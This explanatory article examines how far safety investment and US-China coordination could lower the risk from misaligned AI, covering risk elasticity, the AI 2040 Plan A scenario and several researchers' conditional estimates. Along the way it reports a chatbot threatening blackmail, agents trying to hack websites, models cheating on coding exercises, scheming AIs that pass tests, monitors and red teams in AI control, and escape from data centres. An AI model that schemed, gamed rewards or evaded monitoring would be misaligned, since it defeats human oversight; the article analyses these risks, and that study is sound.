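# How far safety investment and coordination could reduce the risk from misaligned AI

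## What it means for risk to respond to effort

AI safety research tries to stop advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it deals with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment can arise because companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train a large network until its outputs score well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and a system can score well while aiming at something other than what its trainers had in mind. Many researchers think that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause a catastrophe for all of humanity. They disagree about how likely this is and, usually less explicitly, about how far the likelihood would fall if the world put more time, money and cooperation into preventing it. Stating the second disagreement precisely requires some vocabulary and a little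 arithmetic.

### Misalignment, takeover and catastrophe

Misaligned systems already exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, cites an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, threaten and hack them. Nobody had intended that output, and the review leaves open whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse. In more recent cases with more at stake, misaligned AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) have tried to hack government websites and outside companies, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which is about companies handing their AI research over to such agents.

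AI takeover is a much stronger notion, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. The literature more often uses the term "loss of control", but definitions vary. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* includes cases where humans lose control only temporarily. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the international review's narrower definition, which requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". Only the "impossible" cases come close to takeover. Humans could also lose control in many ways that don't involve misalignment, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out. So a probability of "loss of control" is not a probability of takeover, and can easily be much higher.

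An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The term comes from the wider study of threats to humanity, and Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) takes its definition from the philosopher Toby Ord. Takeover is one route to such a catastrophe, even if people survive it, because survivors with no further say over their future have lost most of what they might have had.

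### What counts as effort

Effort means the resources people use to lower the risk: money, researchers, computing power, work by AI systems, and time spent delaying more capable systems. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* groups the ways to use this effort into alignment research, standards and monitoring, AI projects that are successful and careful, and information security.

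Different kinds of effort don't convert into one another at a fixed rate, so "twice the effort" is vaguer than it sounds. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that starts with 50% of its computing power in research on more capable models, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. More computing power for safety has to come out of one of the other two shares. If it comes from serving customers, more capable models still arrive on schedule, but if it comes from capability research, they arrive later. In the model, that delay gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new level of capability, but it also exposes the world for longer to models at each level that might already escape control.

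The safety tax is the extra cost or delay of building a safe system instead of an unsafe one of equal capability. Gan's model has a similar quantity, a cap on the services that customers may lose for the sake of safety, which is about two months' worth in the main case. Lead time is how far ahead of its rivals a developer or country is, measured in time that it can use to work on safety. One scenario in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes that the leading company is responsible and that its managers would slow down for several months to lower the risk of takeover.

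### Elasticity

Economists measure how strongly one quantity responds to another by an elasticity. For risk and effort it is the percentage change in the probability of catastrophe for a one per cent change in effort. For large changes one uses logarithms:

elasticity = ln(new risk ÷ old risk) ÷ ln(new effort ÷ old effort)

In a hypothetical case, effort doubles and the risk falls from 40% to 20%. Risk has changed by a factor of one half and effort by a factor of two, so the elasticity is ln(0.5) ÷ ln(2) = −1. If effort instead quadruples and the risk falls only from 40% to 30%, the elasticity is ln(0.75) ÷ ln(4), or about −0.2. If this second elasticity stayed constant, each doubling of effort would remove about 13% of the remaining risk, and halving the risk would take nearly thirty times the effort.

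The formula uses logarithms because an elasticity calculated from plain percentages depends on the direction of the change. If doubling effort halves the risk, effort rises by 100% and risk falls by 50%, which suggests an elasticity of −0.5. In reverse, effort falls by 50% and risk rises by 100%, which suggests −2. The logarithmic formula gives −1 both ways. It can't start from zero effort, because zero has no logarithm, but this matters less than it might seem because zero effort is hard to imagine. A company that wants to sell a product will do some work to make it behave.

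The elasticity is not necessarily negative. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, assumes that AI poses an existential threat and argues that, under certain further assumptions, safety measures are dangerous. Its central analogy is a rock climber who is bound to fall, and for whom better equipment only means falling from higher up. The paper presents this argument as a surprising challenge and ends with possible replies.

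### Points, ratios and odds

Elasticity uses ratios of risk. The same change can look quite different in percentage points or in odds (the chance of catastrophe divided by the chance of avoiding it). Of the five changes in the table, the third and fourth come from Gan's model, in which the effect of one policy (moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on) depends on the initial risk. Gan presents these results as the output of a scenario, and they are not estimates of the real risk. The other three rows are invented.

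| Change in risk | Fall in percentage points | New risk ÷ old risk | Odds before and after | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 20% | 20 | 0.50 | 0.67 to 0.25 | 2.7 |
| 40% to 30% | 10 | 0.75 | 0.67 to 0.43 | 1.6 |
| 75% to 51% (Gan) | 24 | 0.68 | 3.00 to 1.04 | 2.9 |
| 25% to 14% (Gan) | 11 | 0.56 | 0.33 to 0.16 | 2.0 |
| 98% to 96% | 2 | 0.98 | 49 to 24 | 2.0 |

Inside the model, Gan's policy has almost exactly the same effect in the dangerous world as in the safer one, but which world seems to benefit more depends on how the change in risk is measured. Risk falls by over twice as many percentage points in the dangerous world, but by a larger proportion in the safer one, 44% against 32%. Measured in odds, the reduction is again larger in the dangerous world. Gan builds the risk up from a hazard, the chance of catastrophe per month if none has happened yet, and safety knowledge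 scales that hazard down. The rounded probabilities imply that the total hazard falls by a little under half in each world, so the columns disagree entirely because they use different measures.

Percentage points are usually the right measure of a policy's worth, because removing one point of risk adds one point to the chance of survival, whatever the starting risk. Ratios and odds are better for comparing claims about how a problem behaves. The last row of the table shows how a ratio alone can mislead. The risk falls only from 98% to 96%, a small proportional change, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe doubles from 2% to 4%.

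### Two ways to get a low elasticity

If a doubling of effort produced that last row, the elasticity would be about −0.03. A problem that is too hard for the available effort would have an elasticity this close to zero. In the forum post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Thomas Kwa lists some reasons why a problem might barely respond to resources. It may have no solution even in principle, or nobody may know how to approach it. His example for both is teleportation, where hiring more researchers would not help much because they wouldn't know where to begin.

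An elasticity near zero can also come from a problem that is already easy. Perhaps companies fix misalignment as part of making products that work, leaving a 2% risk from freak accidents that further research would barely reduce. Doubling the effort might then take the risk from 2% to 1.9%, for an elasticity of about −0.07. (If it took the risk from 2% to 1% instead, the elasticity would be −1, the same as in the first worked case, but the risk would fall by one percentage point instead of twenty.) Someone who believes that only a halt to AI development would help and someone who believes that there is little to worry about can therefore agree that extra safety work hardly changes the risk. An elasticity quoted without the level of risk hides their disagreement about how large the risk is.

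### All the effort so far, and the next unit

The average effect of effort is the total fall in risk divided by total spending, while the marginal effect is the fall that the next unit of spending would bring. The marginal effect is smaller than the average when the best opportunities are funded first. For example, if the risk would be 60% with no safety spending, 30% with one billion dollars and 27% with two billion, the average effect is 16.5 percentage points per billion, but the second billion removes only 3.

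In a talk, Cotton-Barratt (2016) compares diminishing returns to gold mining, where the first people to arrive pick nuggets off the ground and later ones need shovels and then heavy machinery. In AI safety, he says, the first book on superintelligence mattered much more than the 101st will. He concludes that "high priority" can mean either that a problem deserves a lot of money in total or that the next dollar would do a lot of good. A problem can be high priority in the first sense but not the second if others have already spent a lot on it.

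In his talk, Cotton-Barratt also defines tractability, a close relative of the elasticity of risk, as the proportion of a solution that one gets for a proportional increase in work. Tractability measures progress relative to the whole problem, whereas elasticity measures it relative to the current risk. Suppose the whole problem is a risk of 40% and each doubling of work removes a tenth of that original risk, or 4 percentage points. Tractability stays the same throughout, but elasticity changes. The first doubling takes the risk from 40% to 36%, an elasticity of about −0.15, and a later one takes it from 8% to 4%, an elasticity of −1.

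Early effort isn't always the most productive, though. A commenter under Kwa's post gives the example of the COVID vaccine, where going from $1 million to $2 million would not have given an appreciable chance of solving the problem, because neither sum could pay for distribution to billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. *Against neglectedness* makes a related point about problems where most of the benefit arrives with the last part of the solution. For those it recommends using the average value of each per cent solved, since the value of the next per cent is close to nothing until the end, when it becomes enormous. If alignment is like this, a disappointing return on the work so far is weak evidence about the return on a much larger programme. The response curve is the full relation between total effort and remaining risk. Cotton-Barratt argues that,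 for a problem of unknown difficulty, expected benefits should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources.

### Making the effort, and finding oneself in a world that makes it

A conditional risk estimate is a probability of catastrophe given a stated level of effort or coordination. "Given" can mean that someone intervenes to bring about that level and leaves everything else unchanged, or it can restrict the estimate to possible futures where that level occurs, which may differ from other futures in other ways too.

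Risk can be higher in futures with more effort even when effort reduces it. Suppose misalignment is equally likely to be mild or severe. If it is mild, the risk is 10% with little effort and 5% with a lot. If it is severe, the risk is 70% with little effort and 50% with a lot. Moving from little effort to a lot in every case would lower the average risk from 40% to 27.5%. But suppose governments react to warning signs, so that they make a lot of effort in 80% of the severe futures and only 20% of the mild ones. The risk is then 41% among futures with a lot of effort and 22% among those with little. Comparing these figures would suggest that effort nearly doubles the risk, even though it lowers the risk in both the mild and severe cases.

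The bias can also run the other way. Countries that can agree on a slow, careful approach to AI and stick to it are probably better governed in general, and some of the low risk in those futures would be due to better governance. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt 2025), for example, ranks scenarios by political will and lead time together, so moving from one plan to the next changes both. It's hard to say in advance which of the two biases is larger for AI.

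### Why one overall figure is not enough

When people give a single probability of catastrophe, they are implicitly averaging over how much effort they expect. Each conditional risk counts in proportion to the chance of that level of effort. Here are two imaginary forecasters who agree on how likely each level is:

| Level of effort | Chance of this level | Risk according to Anna | Risk according to Ben |
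|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 50% | 46% | 32% |
| Moderate (4 times as much) | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Great (16 times as much) | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| Overall | | 30% | 30% |

Anna's overall figure is 0.5 × 46 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 30%, and Ben's is 0.5 × 32 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 25 = 30%. They would appear to agree in a survey that recorded only the total. But Anna thinks that going from little effort to great effort would remove 41 points of risk (an elasticity of about −0.8), while Ben thinks it would remove 7 (about −0.09). She therefore has reason to support very expensive measures that he would consider mostly a waste.

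Forecasters can also agree on the conditional risks and still reach very different overall figures. A third forecaster, Carla, accepts all of Anna's conditional risks but is more hopeful about politics, and puts the chances of the three levels at 10%, 30% and 60%. Her overall figure is just under 14%. The large gap between her figure and Anna's comes entirely from their different expectations of what governments and companies will do, though it looks like a disagreement about the danger of AI.

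The averaging is valid only if the conditional figures describe the futures in which each level of effort actually occurs, but the value of effort depends on what would happen if someone brought it about. Anna's 41 points measure what a great effort would achieve only if she believes that the futures in her top and bottom rows differ in no other important way.

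## The case that time, investment and cooperation would cut the risk sharply

The imaginary forecaster Anna, who thinks that a great effort would remove most of the risk, has real counterparts. The most detailed case for something like her position is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo published in July 2026. They describe year by year how the world could delay superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at practically everything) until 2040, and they call this course Plan A. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the project, gives much of the reasoning in a long podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). He doesn't set it out formally, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

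1. Aligning very capable AI is hard, but people can probably do it.
2. The world puts far less effort into safety than it could.
3. Rivalry between companies and between countries leaves too little time to find failures and fix them.
4. Cooperation, above all between the United States and China, would supply that time.
5. A large, cooperative effort would therefore cut the risk of catastrophe steeply.

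### What each premise needs

The first premise holds only if alignment is too hard for companies to solve just by making products that work, but easy enough for researchers to make progress. Current models don't settle whether both conditions are met. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes most of today's language models as "pretty well aligned" but expresses serious worry about future ones. Kokotajlo thinks that people can control today's AIs, to the extent that they can, because they have had some time to work with them and the AIs "are not that smart". Failures are easy to spot in such systems, but may not be in a system that can tell when it is being tested.

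The second premise requires that there be useful safety work that people could do but don't, not just that safety budgets are small. One of Kokotajlo's examples is training data. Companies train their models on coding exercises, and some of these probably have no honest solution, so a model can earn its reward on them only by cheating. Companies keep finding and removing such exercises, but he thinks the race keeps this from being their highest priority. That is plausible, although companies also have commercial reasons to stop their products from cheating. The premise would be better supported if the neglected work also dealt with failures that customers would never notice.

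The premise about rivalry depends heavily on when superintelligence would otherwise arrive. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AIs will do all AI research by the end of 2028, with superintelligence probably following soon after. If superintelligence is instead twenty years away, the world gets its extra decade without any agreement, and a deal would add much less.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a few months would probably not be enough to fix failures, partly because the worst ones may be invisible. An AI that is scheming (hiding misaligned aims to pursue them later) would behave well in tests, so developers can't rely on the usual cycle of trying something, seeing what breaks and fixing it. He also expects several changes in the basic design of AI before superintelligence, each with several training runs. Developers may have to stop and start again more than once, and these delays would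 add up.

Safer designs can also be less efficient, a disadvantage known as the safety tax. Today's models do much of their reasoning in written steps that people can read. In Kokotajlo's hypothetical case, a design that reasoned in an internal code, which researchers call "neuralese", might be five times as efficient, but it would defeat safety methods that rely on reading the steps. A company that kept the readable design would give up that fivefold gain, which it could hardly do with a rival close behind.

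Cooperation requires governments to reach an agreement and keep it, and the columnist in Semafor's *View* (2026) thought this part of the plan read a bit like a fairy tale. The agreement also has to restrain whatever drives AI progress. One commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that if researchers can publish freely, they will probably find a learning method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which limits on giant data centres would not prevent. Another replies that Plan A includes significant attempts to slow the improvement of algorithms, and a third thinks about 90% of such improvement depends on large amounts of computing power. People also have to use the time for safety work, because a pause in which they learned nothing would only postpone the danger.

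### The deal and the limits on AI progress

Plan A is a recommendation, and its authors put the chance that anything like it will happen at only 5–20%. In their scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not stepped in, according to the AI Futures Project's announcement. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains the ground rule of the exercise: American leaders make only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats if cheating pays. (Alexander wrote some of the scenario's text but is not one of its authors.)

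In one scenario, AI is the top issue in the 2028 US presidential election, and the winner offers China a deal. A summary by the Japanese technology site ITmedia, *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* (2026), dates the agreement to 2029. Both countries stop developing new models but keep using their existing ones, and by 2030 most of the world's countries have joined a consortium to manage further development.

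Because neither government trusts the other, they need a deal that works even when one side tries to cheat, and they get it by controlling chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so auditors from both countries can make sure that new chips go to licensed customers. Most existing chips are hard to hide because they sit in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and inspectors can use sales records to find others. The authors estimate that inspectors could track down 98.5% of the world's stock. Both countries then move their chips to licensed sites that the other side can inspect. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, but Alexander thinks engineers could have it ready in one or two years.

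The deal forbids a rapid "intelligence explosion", in which AIs automate AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one. Companies must publish what they do in the data centres where they train models, including their architectures and alignment techniques, though conversations with customers stay private. Publication lets outside scientists check the work. It also lets companies in other countries catch up, which Kokotajlo welcomes because he doesn't want one firm or government to control the only powerful AI. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing power that the other has added since signing, for example with kill switches. Without this provision, a renewed race could begin with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as the old one, and the deal would have made things worse.

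From the early 2030s, the two countries gradually raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. This is a controlled takeoff, in which people continue to build more capable AI, but slowly and under international agreement, while safety work keeps pace. In the mid-2030s they stop raising the ceiling. By then AIs match top human experts in basically every profession, a level they would have reached in 2030 without the deal. The deal slows the growth of AIs' intelligence but hardly slows their use. Companies can still make more copies of these AIs, and they make so many that governments have to limit economic growth to about one doubling a year. By 2036 only 8% of Americans have jobs.

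### The safety work

Developers in the scenario begin by assuming that their AIs may be misaligned. They concentrate on control, which means preventing an AI from doing serious harm whatever its aims. Several AIs from other companies watch everything an AI does and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Red teams (people and AIs who play the attacker) try to get past the monitoring, and whenever they succeed, engineers strengthen it. The data centres' links to the outside world are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards search people for USB drives.

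Kokotajlo thinks control is achievable for AIs at human level, because a human expert can still judge whether their work is right. He and his co-authors don't expect the same methods to control a superintelligence, which is why the ceiling on AI capability stays fixed for several years.

With control in place, researchers can do ordinary science. They change the training, see how the AI's behaviour changes, and try again. They deliberately create and study some misaligned models under tight security. They also improve interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, and since nobody is racing, they can redesign the AIs to be easier to understand. Kokotajlo is optimistic that a couple of years of this, with huge investment, would produce expert-level AIs that are honest for reasons researchers understand well enough to put in a textbook. He calls such AIs "non-robustly" aligned.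 Nobody could prove that they would stay honest in every future situation, or that the AIs they went on to design would be honest too.

These honest AIs would then take over most of the research. Kokotajlo imagines a billion of them thinking at a hundred times human speed, or a hundred billion researcher-years per calendar year. Alexander more cautiously suggests tens of billions in total. The AIs would look for a robust solution, perhaps a new kind of AI whose behaviour mathematicians can prove things about. People who trusted one generation of AIs could then let it design the next. In the scenario, governments give the AIs the final say over things like nuclear missiles around 2040, once they are very confident in the result, while humans continue to make ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, though Alexander says that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs think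 they need that long.

Kokotajlo says that alignment is probably solvable, though he doesn't claim to know the solution and accepts that there may be no robust one. He believes that people can produce honest expert-level AIs by fairly familiar methods, and that an enormous workforce of them would probably find the rest of the solution. Without those AIs, he thinks, even a decade would probably be too short. He thinks a great effort would probably succeed, but he expects that people will not solve the problem in time because he doubts that the world will make that effort.

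### What a few months of lead would buy

One of the plan's supplements is a rough set of notes by Greenblatt and Larsen for a company that has to manage without such a deal. The scenario with a responsible leading company that would slow down for several months comes from these notes. In it, the company's rivals are 1 to 12 months behind, and its managers lean towards going ahead despite the danger. The notes would also apply if the US government were willing to regulate AI companies as strictly as it could without losing to China. Greenblatt and Larsen write that takeover is arguably still the most likely outcome even if the company follows their advice.

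A decade is 10 to 120 times as long as those leads. If takeover is likely with a few months and unlikely with a well-run decade, the risk must fall a long way somewhere between the two. But Greenblatt and Larsen also helped write Plan A, and both judgements rest on much the same picture of how alignment research would go, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

Besides allowing extra time, Plan A has companies publish their methods and foreign inspectors watch the training, and it leaves nobody with much to gain by cutting corners. A secretive company with a ten-year lead might therefore do considerably worse than the world in the scenario.

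### Success with little extra effort

Holden Karnofsky, who also wrote the playbook on ways to reduce AI risk, is more hopeful about poorly prepared worlds. In a 2023 essay, *Success without dignity*, he argued that humanity has a real chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries. Success would then depend heavily on luck. For instance, fairly basic precautions might turn out to be enough to make the first AIs of roughly human level safe, and those AIs could then help make later ones safe. He still saw good reason to work on reducing the risk, because he thought the outcome could go many different ways and that extra effort is most valuable in that situation.

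The reasoning relies on an S-shaped curve, which is flat where success is nearly impossible or nearly certain and steep in between. Suppose a certain amount of extra work always halves the odds of catastrophe. It would lower a 50% risk by 17 percentage points, to 33%, but a 98% risk by only two points, to 96%, and a 2% risk by only one point, to 1%.

This gives people a reason to work on safety even if nothing like Plan A happens, since they don't need a decade for their work to matter. It also weakens the premise about rivalry, because if Karnofsky is right, a few months might sometimes be enough.

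However, Karnofsky's conclusion follows only if a good part of the uncertainty is about problems of medium difficulty, where a bit more work could change the result. A risk of 50% doesn't by itself put the world on that steep part of the curve. Someone might say 50% because they think alignment is either easy or impossible and can't tell which. More work would then change almost nothing, because it makes little difference to either kind of problem.

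### Whether a decade would be enough

Kokotajlo's argument has a similar gap. Its first premise carries most of the weight, and "probably solvable" is too weak to support a steep fall in risk. Imagine two forecasters, Dina and Erik, who are both certain that people would solve alignment eventually, and who disagree only about how long it would take:

| Time needed to solve alignment | Dina | Erik |
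|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 20% | 20% |
| 1 to 10 years | 40% | 10% |
| More than 10 years | 40% | 70% |

If running out of time always means catastrophe, Dina and Erik would both put the risk at 80% after one year of work. With ten years, Dina's estimate would fall to 40%, an elasticity of about −0.3, but Erik's would fall only to 70%, an elasticity of about −0.06. Both accept that alignment is hard but solvable. Erik could also accept everything in the argument about neglected work, rivalry and cooperation, and still expect a decade of work to achieve little. The conclusion holds only if there is a substantial chance that solving alignment would take longer than the race would allow but less time than the deal would provide.

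A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggests that humanity could be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. Kokotajlo would answer that an AI workforce could fit centuries of thinking into a few calendar years. If that works, calendar time is a poor guide to how much research gets done, and even a very hard problem might be solved by 2040.

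The plan works only if people first obtain expert-level AIs that are actually honest, and they have to do that with much less help. According to Kokotajlo, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long been pessimistic about alignment, expect the plan to fail at this step. They think the people in charge would approve AIs that seem aligned but aren't. Having a billion researchers would then be no reassurance, because they would be working on the safety of their successors with aims that nobody had checked properly.

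Hidden failures make this problem worse. Kokotajlo argues that they make three months too short, but if researchers can't tell an honest AI from one that has learned to look honest, ten years may be too short as well. Extra time helps researchers who can tell whether they are making progress. Control, interpretability and the study of models made misaligned on purpose are meant to provide that feedback, and control at least gives researchers a chance to survive their mistakes. This is the weakest part of the argument, because these methods would have to work on AIs as capable as the best human experts, and nobody has yet been able to study such AIs.

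Some people doubt that a decade would be enough, and Kokotajlo replies that governments can leave the ceiling in place for longer if researchers have no robust solution by 2040. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a reader's review, similarly argues that the pace of progress should change as people learn how hard alignment is.

Waiting has its own dangers, though, which is why the plan aims for roughly a decade. The deal could collapse. Alexander points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country could also secretly train a dangerous AI on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors never found, and by the plan's calculations this project would take somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Meanwhile chips and algorithms would keep improving, until a university's computers were enough to train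 something dangerous and inspectors could not find every site. The deal would have to survive only the early part of this if alignment took ten years, but if it took twenty-five, the deal would have to outlast the hidden project and probably several changes of government in Washington. The case for a steep fall in risk would then depend on politics as much as on research.

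## Conditional risk estimates and what they imply

Researchers must rely mostly on judgement to estimate how much lower the risk would be with a well-run decade of AI development than with a rushed race. A few have put numbers on their judgements, and some have given two numbers for the same bad outcome, one assuming more effort and one assuming less. These pairs are much more useful than the single figures people usually quote, though their conditions are often vague.

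### With and without any effort

In 2023, Paul Christiano, who then ran the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, put the chance of AI takeover at 22%. This included a 15% chance that AIs built by humans would take over, and a 7% chance that those AIs would not take over but would build smarter ones, and a takeover would happen later. He assumed in all of these estimates that people will do their best to prevent a takeover. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* turns his figures into diagrams.

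In a comment under his post, Christiano also estimated that human-built AIs would take over with a probability of about 50% if people made no effort to avoid it, compared with 15% given roughly the effort he expects. If effort never causes a takeover, these estimates imply a 50% chance that there is no takeover even without any effort, a 35% chance that the expected effort prevents one, and a 15% chance that a takeover happens despite that effort.

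Karnofsky's argument works only if problems of medium difficulty are fairly likely. They are fairly likely by Christiano's figures, under which effort decides the outcome in over a third of cases.

Christiano thinks companies might avoid takeover simply by trying to make a good product, or because their staff and managers are a little worried. *AN #80*, an issue of a newsletter on alignment research, lists several "saving throws" he considers fairly likely: there may be no problem at all, a little effort may be enough, or people may coordinate not to build destructive AIs. Coordination is a kind of effort, so it can't help explain why half of the no-effort futures turn out fine. When a reader asked how much his numbers depended on current alignment research, Christiano said they had little to do with it. He was mainly unsure how hard the problem is, for example whether models trained to answer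 easy questions honestly would also be honest about hard ones.

One critic put the risk at 95% or more without a radical change in society, because building very capable AI seems easier than aligning it. Christiano thought the gap between 50% and 95% pointed to a real disagreement. But the critic then explained that the 95% applied if whatever measures people tried were insufficient. Insufficient measures lead to catastrophe more or less by definition, so we can learn little from the 95% about how much any particular measure would help.

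Christiano's own condition is unclear in a different way, as he admitted. He doubted that "no effort" was fully coherent, and his answers changed with what he took it to mean. He first compared 50% with no *policy* effort to his 22% for takeover of any kind, then compared 50% to 15% for takeover by human-built AIs. Effort divides the odds of takeover by about 3.5 in the first comparison and by nearly 6 in the second. He added that if nobody ever made any effort, eventual takeover might be 80–90% likely, provided that nothing else went wrong. Comparing the odds for this estimate with those for his 22% gives a factor between 14 and 32.

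Calculating an elasticity also requires a starting level of effort above zero. If "no effort" means a tenth of the effort he expects, the fall from 50% to 15% gives an elasticity of about −0.5. If it means a hundredth, the elasticity is about −0.26.

### The same budget, spent well or badly

Greenblatt stated his conditions more carefully in a forum comment in 2025. He imagined a company that spends 5% of its resources on preventing takeover, beyond any safety work it would do for commercial reasons, and never slows down for long. By default, he thought, an AI that had just become capable enough for people to hand it all remaining safety work would have a 40% chance of scheming. The 5% budget might reduce this to about 15% if spent well, or about 25% if spent as he expects companies to spend it.

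Even an AI that isn't scheming may be unfit to take over safety research. It has to be aligned enough to trust, have good judgement, and do its best on tasks where people can't easily check the result. Greenblatt guessed that the AI would fall short of this 20% of the time with a well-spent budget and 60% of the time with the usual kind of spending. He put the total risk up to this point at about 25% and 70%, respectively.

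Greenblatt's inputs don't quite produce his lower total, though they do produce the higher one. For the lower total, a 15% chance of scheming plus a 20% chance of failure in the remaining 85% of cases comes to 32%. He said these were quick guesses, and he later added a note that the 60% was too pessimistic. One reader had objected that capability research will by then also depend on good judgement in areas that are hard to check, so companies will have their own reasons to get this right. Greenblatt replied that capability researchers get better feedback on their work, partly because a schemer tries to avoid detection.

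Going by his inputs, spending the same 5% budget better removes 38 percentage points of risk. Only 10 come from less scheming, and the other 28 come from making honest AIs fit for the job. If that is even roughly right, a world that doubled its safety budget but spent it in the usual way could reduce risk less than one that kept the old budget and spent it well. A curve that plots risk against total effort can't show this difference.

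Greenblatt then asked whether aligned AIs could keep their successors aligned while the company put 95% of its resources into capabilities. He supposed that over 100,000 of these AIs would need the equivalent of twenty years of work before much smarter AIs arrived. At forty times human speed, twenty years of thinking takes half a calendar year, and he thought it 65% likely that the smarter AIs would arrive within that half year. But the AIs doing the safety work would also improve, which could cut the time they needed to less than three weeks. His final estimate was perhaps an 80% chance that things would be fine.

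Combining this with his earlier inputs gives a total risk of about 76% with the usual spending and 46% with good spending, though Greenblatt didn't do this multiplication himself. Both figures are for a company that never slows down, and in that case a lot of risk would remain even with good spending. Greenblatt thought the real situation was mostly more hopeful, because companies might slow down or follow other plans.

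One reader noted that Greenblatt had previously used an example with fifty times as much AI labour, a million AIs working for a hundred years each. He answered that a factor of fifty was within his margin of error. Another reader argued that if capability research is slow, alignment research probably will be too, because the same obstacles (such as small experiments that don't generalise) would slow both. Greenblatt mostly agreed, but his analysis doesn't account for this link.

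### Tiers of caution

Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at the nonprofit Redwood Research, describes four levels of resources and willingness that might exist inside an AI company. In Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025) they are:

- The "safety case" regime, where the developer wants a chance of less than 1% that its AIs escape in their first year of deployment, and less than 5% if an AI tries pretty hard to get round the safety measures.
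- The rushed reasonable developer, who takes the risk seriously but is in too much of a hurry to be careful or to err on the side of caution.
- The rushed unreasonable developer, who is bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much work into them.
- The existential war regime, where the developer is fighting an enemy and would be as unhappy with defeat as with AI takeover.

In the safety case regime, a developer that only just meets the 5% limit can also meet the 1% limit only if the chance of an AI trying to escape is at most 20%, assuming AIs escape only when they try to. If every schemer tried to escape, Greenblatt's default figure of 40% for scheming would be too high, but his 15% figure would be low enough.

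Shlegeris thinks that competition will probably keep companies out of the safety case regime. He doesn't give a probability of catastrophe for any of the tiers, so they don't provide a response curve, but unlike "no effort", they describe situations that someone could recognise. The tiers also differ in several ways at once. A company that moved up from the third tier to the second would become both more competent and more willing, so giving an unwilling company more money might not have the same effect.

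In a 2023 talk, Shlegeris described what a company might do if it had to deploy very powerful AI soon because its rivals were about to deploy something dangerous. People would use AIs to help judge other AIs' work, and would test each AI in situations where it appeared to have a real opportunity to do something catastrophic. He put the chance of AI takeover at 10–20% if companies followed this kind of plan and deployed such AI within ten years. When he published the talk, he called that risk totally unacceptable and regretted having sounded so relaxed. The risk had felt low to him because his estimate used to be much higher and he spent a lot of time arguing with people who were more pessimistic.

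He also thought it plausible that people should aim for enough coordination to bring the overall risk to 1%, instead of settling for about 10%. For instance, companies could automate research over a decade rather than a year, and find much better arguments that their AIs are safe. He didn't predict that anyone would reach 1%.

In 2026 Shlegeris put the chance of AI takeover within the next ten years at about 35%. That is about twice his earlier estimate, but the two aren't directly comparable because they have different conditions. The 35% includes futures where companies do worse than his plan, which he already considered likely in 2023. It also includes futures where very powerful AI doesn't arrive within the ten years, which lower the figure. If the chance of arrival in that period were 80%, for example, a 35% risk overall would mean a risk of about 44% given arrival. He probably did change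 his mind to some extent, but we can't tell how much from these two estimates.

### The 2021 survey

Bensinger (2021), in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, reports the answers of 44 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, out of about 117 whom he had invited. Most belonged to a handful of organisations, including OpenAI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Bensinger himself worked. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been:

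1. as a result of humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research;
2. as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

The median answers were 20% for too little research and 30% for AI not doing what people intended. The means were about 30% and 40%.

The answers to the question about research are close to conditional estimates. Bensinger told respondents to compare the real world with one that was as similar as possible except for a huge effort on safety research. As an example, he suggested ten thousand top researchers working together for 200 years before human-level AI arrived. If too little research causes a bad future, then enough research would have prevented it. The median answers therefore suggest that such an effort would reduce the risk from 30% to about 10%.

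Subtracting one median from another is a bit crude, but Bensinger also published the individual answers, without names. Of the 43 people who gave exact figures, 14 put the risk from too little research at least as high as the risk from AI not doing what people intended, which suggests they thought a huge effort could remove the whole problem. For another 17, the first figure was lower than the second but more than half of it, and for the other 12 it was half or less. The median ratio was about five sixths. So most of these people thought an enormous research programme would remove most of the risk.

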